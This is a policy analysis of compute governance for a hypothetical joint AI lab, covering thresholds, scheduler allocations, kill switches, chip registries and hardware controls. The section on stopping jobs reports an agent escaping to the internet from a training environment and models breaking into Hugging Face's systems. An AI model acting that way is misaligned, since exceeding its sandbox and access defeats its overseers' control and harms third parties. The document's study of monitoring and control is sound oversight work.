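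Neither Heim and Koessler nor Hooker would use the number of FLOP alone to decide how dangerous a model is, and both sides want compute thresholds updated regularly. They disagree about how useful a threshold is as a filter if some dangerous models fall below it. Heim and Koessler compare compute with the other things a regulator could know before training, most of which are worse indicators, while Hooker judges it by how closely it tracks the risk itself.

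Since 2024 the technical evidence has mostly supported Hooker. Two examples are DeepSeek's R1 and GPT-5, the latter trained with less compute than GPT-4.5. Legislators have stayed closer to Heim and Koessler. Three American states now use compute to decide which developers must report on their models, without banning or capping anything. LawAI, a legal research institute, also called compute thresholds an excellent initial filter in its comments on a draft report for California, and described capability evaluations as a particularly promising complement.

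According to the AI Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the initial threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, but it is still 10^25. The American threshold of 10^26 has also not changed since 2023.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubts that regulators could keep such criteria up to date even if they had the power to, and suggests regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models. A joint lab's council would do that anyway, since it oversees the whole developer. It could have any of the lab's models tested, however small, and would use compute only to decide which ones to look at first. The case for a compute filter is therefore stronger in a joint lab than in a national law, because the council would still oversee any model the filter missed.

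### Which way should the threshold move?

Better methods make a given number of FLOP more dangerous, which is a reason to lower a compute threshold, but cheaper and more plentiful chips bring more models above it, which is a reason to raise it. Maldonado reports that no model on the market had passed 10^26 FLOP when the 2023 order introduced that threshold. xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will be above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

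Laws differ in which of these changes they respond to. Belfield expects thresholds to rise so that they affect only a few frontier systems. The FRONTIER Act would let officials increase the compute threshold, and its summary mentions no power to lower it. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect changes in the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. Forethought's joint project could vary the 10^27 limit as methods improve and as it learns more about what models can do.

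A council has to decide which risk the threshold is for. If it is worried about one fixed ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would fall to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. If the council is worried about abilities that nobody has seen before, the threshold should follow the strongest existing models, and may well rise. A lab adds less to the world's risk when it reproduces an ability that anyone can already buy, although copies without safeguards could still do harm.

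A joint lab at the frontier would mainly need to watch for new abilities. But a threshold that only rises would be unwise. The lab's own experiments may take most of its compute, and they could make the next model much stronger without making it larger.

### Using run size as a trigger

Two thresholds would suit the invented lab better than one. If it divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024, its final runs would total only 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year and never reach 10^26. A lower threshold of 10^25 would apply to at most three final runs a year, and a few weeks of testing for each seems manageable. The rules might look like this:

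| Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|
| A planned total above 10^25 FLOP | Management gives notice before training, and independent evaluators test the model |
| A planned total above 10^26 FLOP | The council votes before training begins |
| Test results beyond those of any model the council has approved | The council votes before training continues or anyone uses the model, whatever its size |
| Major new reinforcement learning, or distillation from a stronger outside model | Evaluators test the model again |

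The rule about test results has a predecessor in an early version of SB 1047. According to *Boiler Wrecks*, that version covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above the operations threshold. The legislature removed this clause by the summer of 2024 under political pressure. Companies may have had good reason to dislike it, since they would have had to predict how regulators would judge a model they had not yet built. The clause would be easier to apply in a joint lab, because the evaluators would have access to every model and could use the same tests on each.

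Before a large run, management could submit evidence about the abilities and risks it expects, details of its information security, and a plan for testing. Belfield suggests that companies should give regulators the same information. Nuclear operators have to make a comparable "safety case" before they build or run a power plant. Belfield thinks governments could eventually require approval for frontier runs, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

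Evaluators should test a model during a long training run, not only at the end. If the invented lab put all its capabilities hours into one model, the run would last 200 days and reach 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Evaluating the model after every 10^26 FLOP would mean a test roughly every two months. The evaluators would need to fine-tune each unfinished version a little first, because a model that has only learned to predict text often does badly on tasks it could do after fine-tuning. The council should also decide in advance which results would stop the run. Otherwise it would decide under pressure, since the run would already have cost about €175 million by the first evaluation, at €2.50 per GPU-hour.

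The trigger can fail by requiring an unnecessary evaluation. This will happen most often when the lab repeats a known method at a slightly larger size, or trains an inefficient model that is weaker than existing ones. If all 50,000 chips stood idle for a week while the evaluators worked, the lab would lose 8.4 million GPU-hours, worth about €21 million at €2.50 each. But it could run other jobs that week, so it would lose much less.

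A compute threshold can also let a dangerous model through. This is most likely just after a breakthrough in methods, when the lab trains from a strong outside model, or when it uses a lot of compute for inference. Yearly revisions may be too slow, since a single discovery could triple efficiency between them. The council could make the lower threshold fall automatically in line with the lab's measured rate of progress, unless it votes to keep the old figure. It could also require management to report any sudden gain in efficiency within days. If the council did nothing, the threshold would tighten, and management would have to ask for a vote to relax it.

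## What would make a compute vote binding?

States that vote a sum of money usually find out late whether the lab kept to it, because auditors compare the accounts with the budget only after the lab has spent for a year. A finance officer can step in sooner by refusing to pay an invoice, but a lab that owns its chips can do a large training run without being billed for much. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s has a full cost of about €175 million, of which electricity is about €6 million if each chip draws 1.2 kilowatts with its cooling, as in the plan for the European lab, and power costs €75 a megawatt-hour. The states paid nearly all of the rest when they bought the chips and built the site.

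A compute allocation can be enforced before the work starts. Every large shared computer has a scheduler, software that queues jobs and assigns chips to them. If the scheduler is set up with the council's allocations, it can reject jobs from a program that has used up its hours.

### From the vote to the machine

Public supercomputing centres already ration their machines by allocating compute. NERSC, the US Department of Energy's main centre for scientific computing, gives each research project a yearly allocation. For every job, it deducts the number of nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine) multiplied by the hours they ran. It deducts twice as much for jobs in the premium queue. When a project's balance reaches zero, its members can submit jobs only to the "overrun" queue, which has the lowest priority and whose jobs the centre may interrupt.

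The overrun queue uses time that would otherwise be lost, much as CERN's experiments use spare processors beyond their pledges. A council that wanted a real ceiling on capabilities work would have to bar that work from such a queue. Slurm, the open-source scheduler that NERSC and many other centres use, can enforce such a ceiling. An administrator can give an account a fixed number of GPU-minutes, after which Slurm starts no more jobs for that account. Another setting holds back any job that would exceed the remaining balance.

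In the invented lab, a vote might reach the machine as follows:

1. The council approves 240 million GPU-hours for capabilities, 120 million for safety and 40 million in reserve.
2. An allocation officer, who works for the council and not for management, enters these figures as the balances of three accounts.
3. A team that wants chips labels its job with a program and with the model that the job is for.
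4. The scheduler checks the balance, runs the job and deducts the hours.
5. The council receives the balances every week, and an alert when an account passes 50%, 75% and 90% of its hours.
6. When an account is empty, the scheduler refuses new jobs, and the officer stops any that are still running.

The alerts resemble a proposal by Egan and Heim, described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Weekly reports seem about right for the invented lab. Its whole machine provides 8.4 million GPU-hours a week, so the council would hear of a 10^26 FLOP run when it was about 12% complete. With monthly reports, the run could be half finished before the council heard of it.

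To enforce a separate vote on large models, the scheduler would have to add up the hours of every job with the same model label, because training is split across several jobs when chips fail and engineers restart from a saved copy. The threshold would have to be set in GPU-hours, because the scheduler does not count FLOP. The 70 million GPU-hours for a run of 10^26 FLOP would fall to about 23 million at 8 bits and 60% utilisation. If the scheduler paused every model at 23 million GPU-hours until the officer had checked its FLOP count, very few runs could pass 10^26 without the council's approval. A model using the full machine would reach the check after about 19 days, and most models would pass it and continue.

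All this depends on honest labels, and software can only help a little with checking them. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power draw, network traffic and memory use. But these classifiers only distinguish AI training from other computing, so the lab would still need experts to settle disputes over whether a training job serves safety or capabilities.

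### A list of every chip

The scheduler controls only the machines connected to it, so the council needs a list of all the others. Belfield proposes a registry that would track each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre to its destruction. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start it. A joint lab could do the same on a small scale by having its suppliers report every delivery to the council as well as to management.

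Belfield expects random audits of the chips to be enough, because a frontier training run needs so many of them. Suppose 1% of the invented lab's 50,000 chips are not at their listed locations. Auditors who check 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99^300). If 10% are missing, 29 checks give the same chance.

Checking a sample of the listed chips can't reveal unlisted ones. The electricity meter is more useful for that. At 1.2 kilowatts each, 50,000 chips draw about 60 megawatts. If the site steadily used 80 megawatts, the auditors would want to know why, since the extra power could run almost 17,000 more chips. Ansari rates such coarse power monitoring as possible now but warns that power alone can't distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation. That matters less at a site used only for AI.

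Machines outside the lab's own sites are harder to include:

| Machine | Who physically controls it | A record that does not come from management | How the council could stop a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own campus | The lab's staff, under the law of the host state | Deliveries, electricity, inspections | Through the scheduler |
| Rented cloud capacity | The cloud provider | Invoices and usage data | By having the provider suspend the lab's account |
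| A member's national supercomputer | The national centre | The centre's own job accounts | By asking the member to close the lab's account |
| A partner company's machines | The company | Whatever the contract promises | Only under the contract |

Cloud providers already record chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network use to bill customers and detect fraud, and they routinely suspend accounts. Ansari therefore classes both the records and the power to suspend as usable today. Each provider sees only its own machines, and a regulator would struggle to combine their records. The joint lab could do this more easily because it is the customer. Its founding agreement could require every provider and partner to send the lab's usage data straight to the council's auditors, and forbid management to use any machine whose owner refuses.

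The council must also be able to check the scheduler's records, which management's engineers maintain. It could take a live copy that management cannot edit and compare it with the meter, the deliveries and the invoices. Belfield mentions a further check, in which auditors send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with an undeclared run may not answer in time. The auditors learn only whether the chip is in use, so management could not object that the check exposes research secrets.

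### The power to stop a job

OpenAI has shown that one organisation can stop its jobs quickly. In November 2026, its *Control Room* described a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including evaluations, data processing and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job.

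*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. Every job has an identity number. To stop a job, a monitoring system or a person sends that number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses. A cache, which temporarily stores recent permissions, can delay the refusal by up to 35 seconds, and OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. The system covers all research on OpenAI's frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research.

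The 35 seconds don't include the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do. In September, an agent reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours (Stan 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, its monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, or they are expected to pause the activity. So a stop could take an hour from detection even if everybody followed the rules, although 凤凰网 reports that the monitors can now also pause a job directly.

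A council of ministers could never decide within an hour, so it would have to give the allocation officer standing authority to stop a job on grounds it had agreed in advance, and review the decision afterwards. Speed matters much less when an account is overspent. Even with all 50,000 chips running, a day's delay would use 1.2 million GPU-hours, half a percent of the capabilities allocation.

Control Room would also stop some kinds of training more directly than others. A reinforcement learning run stalls when the software stops providing the model's attempts. Withholding output presumably would not interrupt a model's initial training, when it learns mostly from existing text and doesn't have to produce output. The joint lab would therefore need both a switch like OpenAI's and a scheduler that can cancel any job.

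The rule that everything stops when the control system fails would cost the invented lab about €125,000 for each hour that all of its chips stood idle, at €2.50 per GPU-hour. That seems acceptable if failures are rare, because without the rule, anyone who wanted to escape the council's control would have a reason to want the system to fail.

OpenAI has also tried something close to job-by-job approval. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, it paused all research jobs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then reviewed them one at a time to decide which could safely resume. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases.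 But if a large company can hold its runs until someone has cleared them, a council could ask a joint lab to do the same.

OpenAI's management runs Control Room and decides when to use it, so the system is evidence only about speed and coverage. A joint lab would have to give control of such a system to someone management can't dismiss. It would also need a separate arrangement for models in public use, because Control Room covers research. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has other means of withdrawing released models.

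### Why the host state can ignore the vote

The allocation officer can overrule management because management works for the council, but the state that hosts the chips does not work for the council. That state controls the police, the courts and the power supply, and most of the staff on site may be its citizens. If it ordered the staff to start a run the council had rejected, the officer could protest but could hardly prevent it. The state could also forbid a run the council had approved.

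The United States has recently shown how much a government can influence labs on its territory, even without a licensing law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a voluntary process in which companies would share new models with the government 30 days before a wider release. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, the White House asked OpenAI to stagger a release before that process existed. Two weeks earlier, an export control directive had prompted Anthropic to act on its most advanced models. A host government could put similar pressure on a joint lab's director.

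A cloud provider physically controls the machines it rents out and is subject to the laws of the country where they are located. If that country's government orders it to cut the lab off, the provider will probably obey, even if that breaches its contract. Forethought's plan could have the reverse problem, because if the company that developed AGI for the project also ran the data centres, the council's officer would need the company's cooperation to stop anything.

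Host countries often promise not to send officials into an international organisation's premises without its permission. A joint lab should get the same promise. It would make a breach obvious and embarrassing, but would not protect the chips from a government that had decided to take them.

### Would shared kill switches restrain the host?

Forethought worries in particular that the United States might take full control of the data centres once the project had created AGI. Its plan would therefore put only half of the project's compute in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Every data centre would have a kill switch that the leaders of all the founding members could access. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt its models and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

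Dividing the chips among countries would slow down a host that defected. If the invented lab kept 25,000 of its 50,000 H100s in the United States, a run of 10^26 FLOP on those chips would take about four months instead of two. With five equal sites in five countries, any one host would need almost ten months. The division would also make the lab's ordinary training runs harder, because the chips in a large run exchange data constantly and distance makes that more difficult. A host that only wanted to use a finished model would need far fewer chips than it takes to train one.

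The kill switch is therefore the more important protection, but Forethought doesn't specify how many leaders must agree before anyone uses it. With nine founding members, the choice looks like this:

| Founders needed for a stop | Who could misuse the switch | Who could block a justified stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | Any founder | Nobody |
| 3 of 9 | Any three founders together | Seven founders together |
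| 6 of 9 | Any six founders together | Four founders together |
| 9 of 9 | Nobody, unless all nine agree | Any founder, including the host |

If one founder could stop the lab alone, a state that had lost a vote could threaten to shut the lab until it got its way. Even without bad faith, if each of the nine founders stopped the whole lab for one week a year, the invented lab would lose 17% of its time, worth about €190 million. If all nine had to agree, the United States could block a stop against itself, so the switch would be useless in the case Forethought wants it for.

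Forethought's voting rules would create the same deadlock if using the switches counted as enforcing the agreement. Enforcement is a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes, and the United States would have 52%, so the other members could never outvote it to use the switches against it. The draft treaty has no clause on the switches, so it is unclear whether their use would count as enforcement.

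Letting any three of the nine founders stop the lab for, say, 72 hours would avoid both extremes. The invented lab would lose 3.6 million GPU-hours, worth €9 million. Work would then resume unless a majority of the founders voted to extend the stop. Each founder should have one vote on the extension, because voting by equity would let the United States end the stop by itself.

Half of the switches would be on American soil, connected to chips that the United States could guard, and no voting rule changes that. A switch protects the other members from a determined host only if the chips themselves stop working without the members' continuing permission.

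### Joint approval before a run

Several proposals would make that permission a condition of starting. Belfield describes "multiparty control", in which the chips for a frontier training run would start work only after all parties had cryptographically approved the run, so each party would in effect hold a veto. Ansari cites a similar design by Petrie and colleagues that would require approval from all, or a majority, of a defined group of governments, and compares it to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons.

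If the council deadlocks, a kill switch leaves the run going, while a joint approval requirement keeps it from starting. If approval must also be renewed, say every 10^26 FLOP or every two months, a deadlock also stops a run that is already under way. This makes joint approval the safer default for a council that mainly fears a dangerous model.

A binding vote would also make the lab easier to paralyse. Suppose Forethought's project required two-thirds of the votes for each large run. The United States would have 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them, for a total of 67%. Losing even half a percentage point would block the run, so all nine would have to agree or make up the missing votes from states that bought shares later. This assumes that the 52% is a share of all equity. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If they bought the 23% on offer and the project left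 those shares out of the count, the American share of the votes would rise to 67.5%. The United States could then approve every run alone, unless the project also required two-thirds of the founders to agree, a condition that Forethought proposes but the draft treaty omits.

The lab could introduce a simple version of joint approval immediately. The scheduler could require digital signatures from council officials in, for example, four countries before letting any model continue past the 23-million-hour mark. Programmers routinely use similar signatures to control changes to important software. The requirement would bind the lab's management but not a host state that took over the scheduler.

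The signature requirement would bind the host only if it were built into the chips, and Ansari reports that no prototype of such a system exists. Nobody has settled how to store the keys, who chooses the signatories or what happens when one of them doesn't answer. It is also unclear how much delay the signatures would add, but a few hours would hardly matter to a two-month run, provided the chips had other work in the meantime. A missing answer is a more serious problem. If the lab treats silence as refusal, one disorganised ministry could hold up the whole program. Treating silence as consent would mean that a government loses its veto whenever it is too busy to answer. A deputy signatory for each state and a deadline of a few days would probably solve most of this.

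### What chips can already do

Ansari's survey, published in April 2026, classifies 20 ways to monitor AI hardware, verify what it does or enforce rules on it. Each has a rating for how close engineers are to a working system. Those most useful to a joint lab are:

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Working systems or functional prototypes exist | Cloud usage records; power monitoring; recognising AI training where the operator cooperates; physical inspection; suspension of cloud accounts |
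| Needs engineering, but no basic research | A chip registry; checking a chip's location by timing its replies; using security features already on commercial chips to confirm what software they run |
| Plausible, but without a working prototype | Tamper-resistant counting of FLOP on the chip; cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model; off-switches inside the chip; disabling chips remotely |
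| Only an idea | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs |

This pattern is awkward for a joint lab because everything in the first row depends on whoever runs the site letting inspectors in or handing over records, and the mechanisms that might restrain an unwilling host are in the last two rows.

Counting FLOP on the chip would be the closest hardware equivalent to a compute allocation. In a design by Petrie, small security blocks on the chip hold an allowance that falls with every authorised computation. When it reaches zero, the blocks stop the parts of the chip they control until a new cryptographic licence arrives. The council could issue a licence for each period's allocation. If it issued no more, the chips would stop by themselves once the remaining allowance ran out. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about half a percent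 of the H100's 80 billion, although Ansari suspects that well-protected blocks would have to be larger.

A milder scheme would slow a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence ran out. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so such licensing is commercially familiar. The H100 also has counters that record its FLOP, memory use and power consumption. Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and Ansari considers them good enough for a cooperative operator but not a hostile one.

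Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take leading chip companies 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to become widespread. A joint lab that buys its own chips would not have to wait for widespread adoption. If development began in 2027, the lab might get suitable chips between mid-2028 and 2031, plus manufacturing time. Since AI chips last about four years, the lab could plan to use them in its second generation of hardware. But a chip company would have to agree to develop a special feature for one customer, and even an order of 400,000 chips may be too small.

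Someone must also control the mechanism that disables the chips. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because it would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, power over everyone else's computers. A European lab that bought American chips with built-in off-switches could restrain its host state but become dependent on Washington. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which many people cite as a model for AI governance, cannot shut down a member's reactors remotely.

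Ansari recommends a more modest standard, borrowed from nuclear inspections. Tampering with the hardware must leave evidence that inspectors can find, but it doesn't have to be impossible. Ansari also warns governments not to pass rules that assume mechanisms nobody has built. A founding agreement could follow both pieces of advice by relying on schedulers, records and inspections now, and requiring the lab to buy chips with stronger controls once they exist.

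### What a council could enforce today

With a scheduler, an independent allocation officer and a good inventory, the council could enforce most of a compute vote against the lab's own management:

| Part of the vote | Against management | Against the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on capabilities hours | Yes, on every machine in the inventory | No |
| Floor for safety | The scheduler can reserve chips, but cannot ensure that the safety team uses them well | No |
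| Separate vote on large models | Mostly, if the model labels are honest | No |
| Emergency stop | Yes, within about a minute of the order | Only if the host cooperates |

A scheduler can enforce a ceiling by refusing jobs, but the floor needs a different setting because the scheduler cannot make a team submit jobs. To guarantee the safety program its 120 million hours, the lab could reserve 15,000 of the 50,000 chips for it all year. Other programs could borrow idle chips from this reserve, but the scheduler would interrupt their jobs as soon as a safety job arrived. Safety researchers would then never have to ask an executive for GPUs, the way OpenAI's superalignment team did.

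If the lab rents all its compute, the council can enforce the yearly total more simply by signing the rental contracts itself and ordering no more than 400 million GPU-hours. Management would need the council's signature to get more, and the provider would have little reason to supply chips that nobody had agreed to pay for.

No mechanism available in 2026 would force a host state to obey a compute vote. If the host disobeyed, the other members could expect to find out quickly, because the usage records would stop arriving or the host would turn their inspectors away. They could then withhold money and recall their staff. Members such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could also refuse to supply chipmaking equipment, but the chips already on site would keep working for several years.

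## Who pays when prices change, and what does a compute budget leave out?

When a council approves a fixed amount of computing, what its member states pay still depends on the price. According to *Notes on Cloud computing principles* (2015), customers who rent computers at the going rate must either pay more for the same allocation when the rate rises or cut the allocation to stay within budget. States that have approved an amount of computing pay the increase, whereas a fixed money budget would leave the lab with less computing.

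Suppose the invented lab rents its 400 million GPU-hours on one-year contracts instead of owning its chips. In April 2026, such contracts typically cost $2.10 to $2.70 an hour for an H100, according to *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a price page from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. At $2.40, the middle of that range, the lab's computing costs $960 million a year.

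| Price per GPU-hour | Compute vote: what 400 million hours cost | Money vote: what $960 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $1.68 (30% lower) | $672 million | 571 million hours |
| $2.40 | $960 million | 400 million hours |
| $3.12 (30% higher) | $1,248 million | 308 million hours |

When prices fall, the states save $288 million if they approved the budget in compute. If they approved it in money, the lab gets 171 million extra hours, which is more than the whole safety program receives. The lab would then grow by 43% without any decision by the states, even if they had wanted to limit it.

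### What happened to prices in 2025 and 2026

A price change of 30% within a year is realistic. The table shows the prices SemiAnalysis recorded for the H100. The composite index also includes short-term rentals, which cost more.

| Period | One-year contract | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $5.78 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| July 2025 | $1.70–2.00 | $2.79 |
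| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes how the price of one-year contracts for Nvidia's H100 chips rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Until late 2025, most people in the industry had expected older chips like the H100 to keep getting cheaper as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, arrived. If a council had approved $680 million in October to pay for 400 million hours, the money would have bought only 289 million hours at the March price. If it had approved the hours instead, the states would have owed $940 million at that price.

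Prices for the newest chips changed even faster. The investor Tunguz reported that the hourly rent of a B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks that spring. Sarı (2026) found in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* that the median advertised price of chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while that of the oldest chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Part of the rise probably comes from more expensive models joining the group. Even so, a lab that wants to stay at the frontier can't count on the falling prices of old hardware.

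Memory chips became scarce too. SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common types in the first quarter of 2026 to be about four and five times what they had been a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new sites. By March it was almost impossible to rent a recent Nvidia chip for any length of time, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. In a market like that, the lab might not get the computing hours the states had approved, even if they were willing to pay.

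Price changes have little effect from month to month on a lab that owns its chips. If the price of electricity doubled, the invented lab would pay about €39 million more a year, roughly 4% of its full computing costs. The main risk is that chip prices rise before it buys. According to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), the price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to more than $40,000 during the shortage of 2023, which would have added at least $750 million to the cost of 50,000 chips. The states would face this risk about every four years, when they voted on a very large purchase to replace the chips. The cost would also depend heavily on Nvidia, which has more than 80% of the market and largely sets the price.

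### Flat budgets on the collider's computing grid

The agencies that fund CERN's computing grid planned for flat budgets and assumed that the same money would buy about 15% more computing each year. Around 2022, the LHCC, CERN's committee for the collider experiments, noted that this gain had not happened for two years. A site with a flat budget could then buy about 24% less computing than planned (1 − 1/1.15²).

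A more recent case is the group of American institutes that supplies computing to the ALICE experiment. For 2026 it had to supply 8.22% of ALICE's needs, or about 12,600 recent processor cores, plus 14.7 petabytes of disk. In April, Chakaberia (2026, *ALICE-USA Computing Project PEAP 2026 Overview*) told the group that one server had been quoted at twice the price of a similar machine about a year before. The group had planned its purchases before prices jumped. It was now weighing how much to spend on processors and how much on disk at both of its sites, and pressing for a larger hardware budget.

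AI demand was only part of the trouble. The group had received almost no money for hardware in 2025, many of its processors were out of warranty, and its plan already relied on spare computing from elsewhere to meet about a sixth of its processor obligation. Chakaberia called a 2026 plan without a known budget "pure speculation". The obligation stayed fixed in cores and petabytes, but nobody had promised to pay for them whatever they cost, so the managers bore the price risk. Managers of a joint AI lab would bear the same risk if the council approved compute hours while members' contributions stayed fixed in money.

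### Weitzman's argument

Economists have a standard argument about when to fix an amount and when to let it respond to cost. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) considers a regulator that has to act before it knows what something, such as cleaner air, will cost to produce. The regulator can order a quantity. Or it can set a price and let producers choose the quantity once they know their costs. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of setting a price is:

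Advantage of a price = σ² × (c − b) / 2c²

Here σ² measures the uncertainty about costs, c is how steeply the cost of one more unit rises as output grows, and b is how steeply the benefit of one more unit falls. If b is larger than c, the result is negative and the regulator should fix the quantity, which makes sense when a small shortfall does a lot of harm. If c is larger, requiring an exact quantity could be very expensive for little extra benefit.

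A compute vote fixes a quantity, while a money vote fixes the total bill rather than the price, so the lab gets fewer hours when the price rises. The formula also works badly for a small lab that rents at the market rate. Such a lab can buy more hours without raising the price, so c is close to zero, and so is the formula's denominator.

The reasoning about benefits does carry over. Suppose that at $2.40 the last of the 400 million hours is worth exactly what it costs. As the lab gets fewer hours, it drops the least useful jobs first, so the last hour it still buys is worth more. When the price rises to $3.12, the states would ideally cut hours until the last one is worth $3.12. How far they should cut depends on how quickly that value climbs:

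| Rise in the last hour's value for each million hours cut | Ideal hours at $3.12 | Loss from a compute vote (400 million hours) | Loss from a money vote (308 million hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 328 million | $26 million | $2 million |
| 4 cents | 382 million | $6 million | $110 million |

The losses come from either paying $3.12 for hours that are worth less or failing to buy hours that are worth more. With these invented numbers, the compute vote is better whenever the ideal cut is less than half of the 92 million hours that the money vote cuts.

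When a lab loses compute hours, the value of another hour probably rises slowly for experiments, because the lab can drop the least promising ones. It rises steeply for a large training run, which may be worth little if the lab has to abandon it 80% of the way through. Compute also tends to become more expensive when AI becomes more useful, which is another reason to hold the hours steady. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the 2026 price increase to demand for AI agents. If so, an hour is probably also worth more to the lab. This reason doesn't apply when a memory shortage raises prices.

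A ceiling on capabilities work should depend on how much harm extra computing could do, which the rental price does not measure.

### Staff, data, buildings, energy and security

GPU-hours also leave out much of what a lab spends. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The estimates include experiments as well as the final training run, and charge each model only for the part of the hardware's life it used.

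| | Share of cost, counting staff shares in the company | Share of cost without them |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

These figures describe models released between 2020 and 2023. The staff estimates are rough because Cottier and colleagues had to work from contributor lists and public pay data. The estimates also exclude people who run the data centres. In the European plan by Juijn and colleagues, staff account for 14% of the budget and energy for 5%. The staff share is lower partly because that plan counts the whole price of the hardware and offers no equity.

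Buildings, cooling and power equipment take another 21% of the European budget. A council that approves GPU-hours pays for these indirectly, since the chips can't run without them. Data and security are easier to overlook, and neither has its own line in that budget. Abecassis and colleagues say that the most expensive data comes from experts who label and annotate examples, and that private companies usually own it. They also mention reports that the strongest closed models have crossed risk thresholds above which their weights need heavy protection. Guards, secure buildings and staff vetting cost money no matter how many GPU-hours the lab uses.

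Parliaments would therefore have to appropriate money even if the council voted only on compute. Member states pay their contributions out of national budgets, and finance ministries need a figure in their own currency. If the price rose after the council's vote, each government would have to ask its parliament for more money or leave part of its share unpaid. The price rise between October 2025 and March 2026 would have added $260 million to the invented lab's bill, or about $29 million for each of nine equal members. If one member had refused to pay the increase, the lab would have lost about 12 million hours.

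Parliaments also have to approve hardware long before anyone uses it. Cottier and colleagues put the amortised cost of GPT-4's final training run, including energy, at $40 million, but the hardware used for it cost about $800 million to buy.

Staff costs matter most for the safety program. Its 120 million hours would give each of 300 researchers about 50 chips for the year. Those researchers would cost €150 million at the €500,000 a year that the European plan assumes, in addition to the €300 million that the hours cost at €2.50 each. A compute floor doesn't cover that €150 million. If the program could afford or recruit only 225 people and each kept 50 chips busy, it would use 90 million hours and leave 30 million unused, but the council would still record that safety had its full allocation.

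Management could hide a shortage of safety researchers by giving each one more chips, but researchers who are short of time may not have good experiments to run on them. AI systems that do research could eventually use some of the compute hours in place of the missing staff. Until they can do so reliably, the council should see the number of safety researchers and their budget alongside the compute hours.

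### What should happen to unused hours?

The safety program can't save its 30 million spare hours for later, just as CERN's grid can't save processor time. Electricity has much the same problem, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, cites electricity as a precedent in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026).

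If the council let safety carry the hours over, safety would have 150 million hours the next year, but the lab would still have only 400 million in total. The extra 30 million hours would use up three-quarters of the 40-million-hour reserve or come out of capabilities. After three such years, the carried-over hours would reach 90 million, more than twice the reserve, and management would have a strong reason to ask the council to cancel them.

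The claim on saved hours also changes in value. *The Quantum Internet (Technical Version)* (2025) prices a future block of computing at its cost at that time, discounted for interest, because nobody can buy computing early and store it. Thirty million hours saved when the rent was $1.70 an hour would be worth $51 million that year, but about $70 million if the lab had to supply them when the rent was $2.35. New chips would increase the claim's value further if the council counted plain GPU-hours instead of H100-equivalents. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) treats reserved compute as a promise that the seller may break, for a product that ages with each new generation of hardware. In a joint lab, a later council could break that promise by refusing to supply the saved hours.

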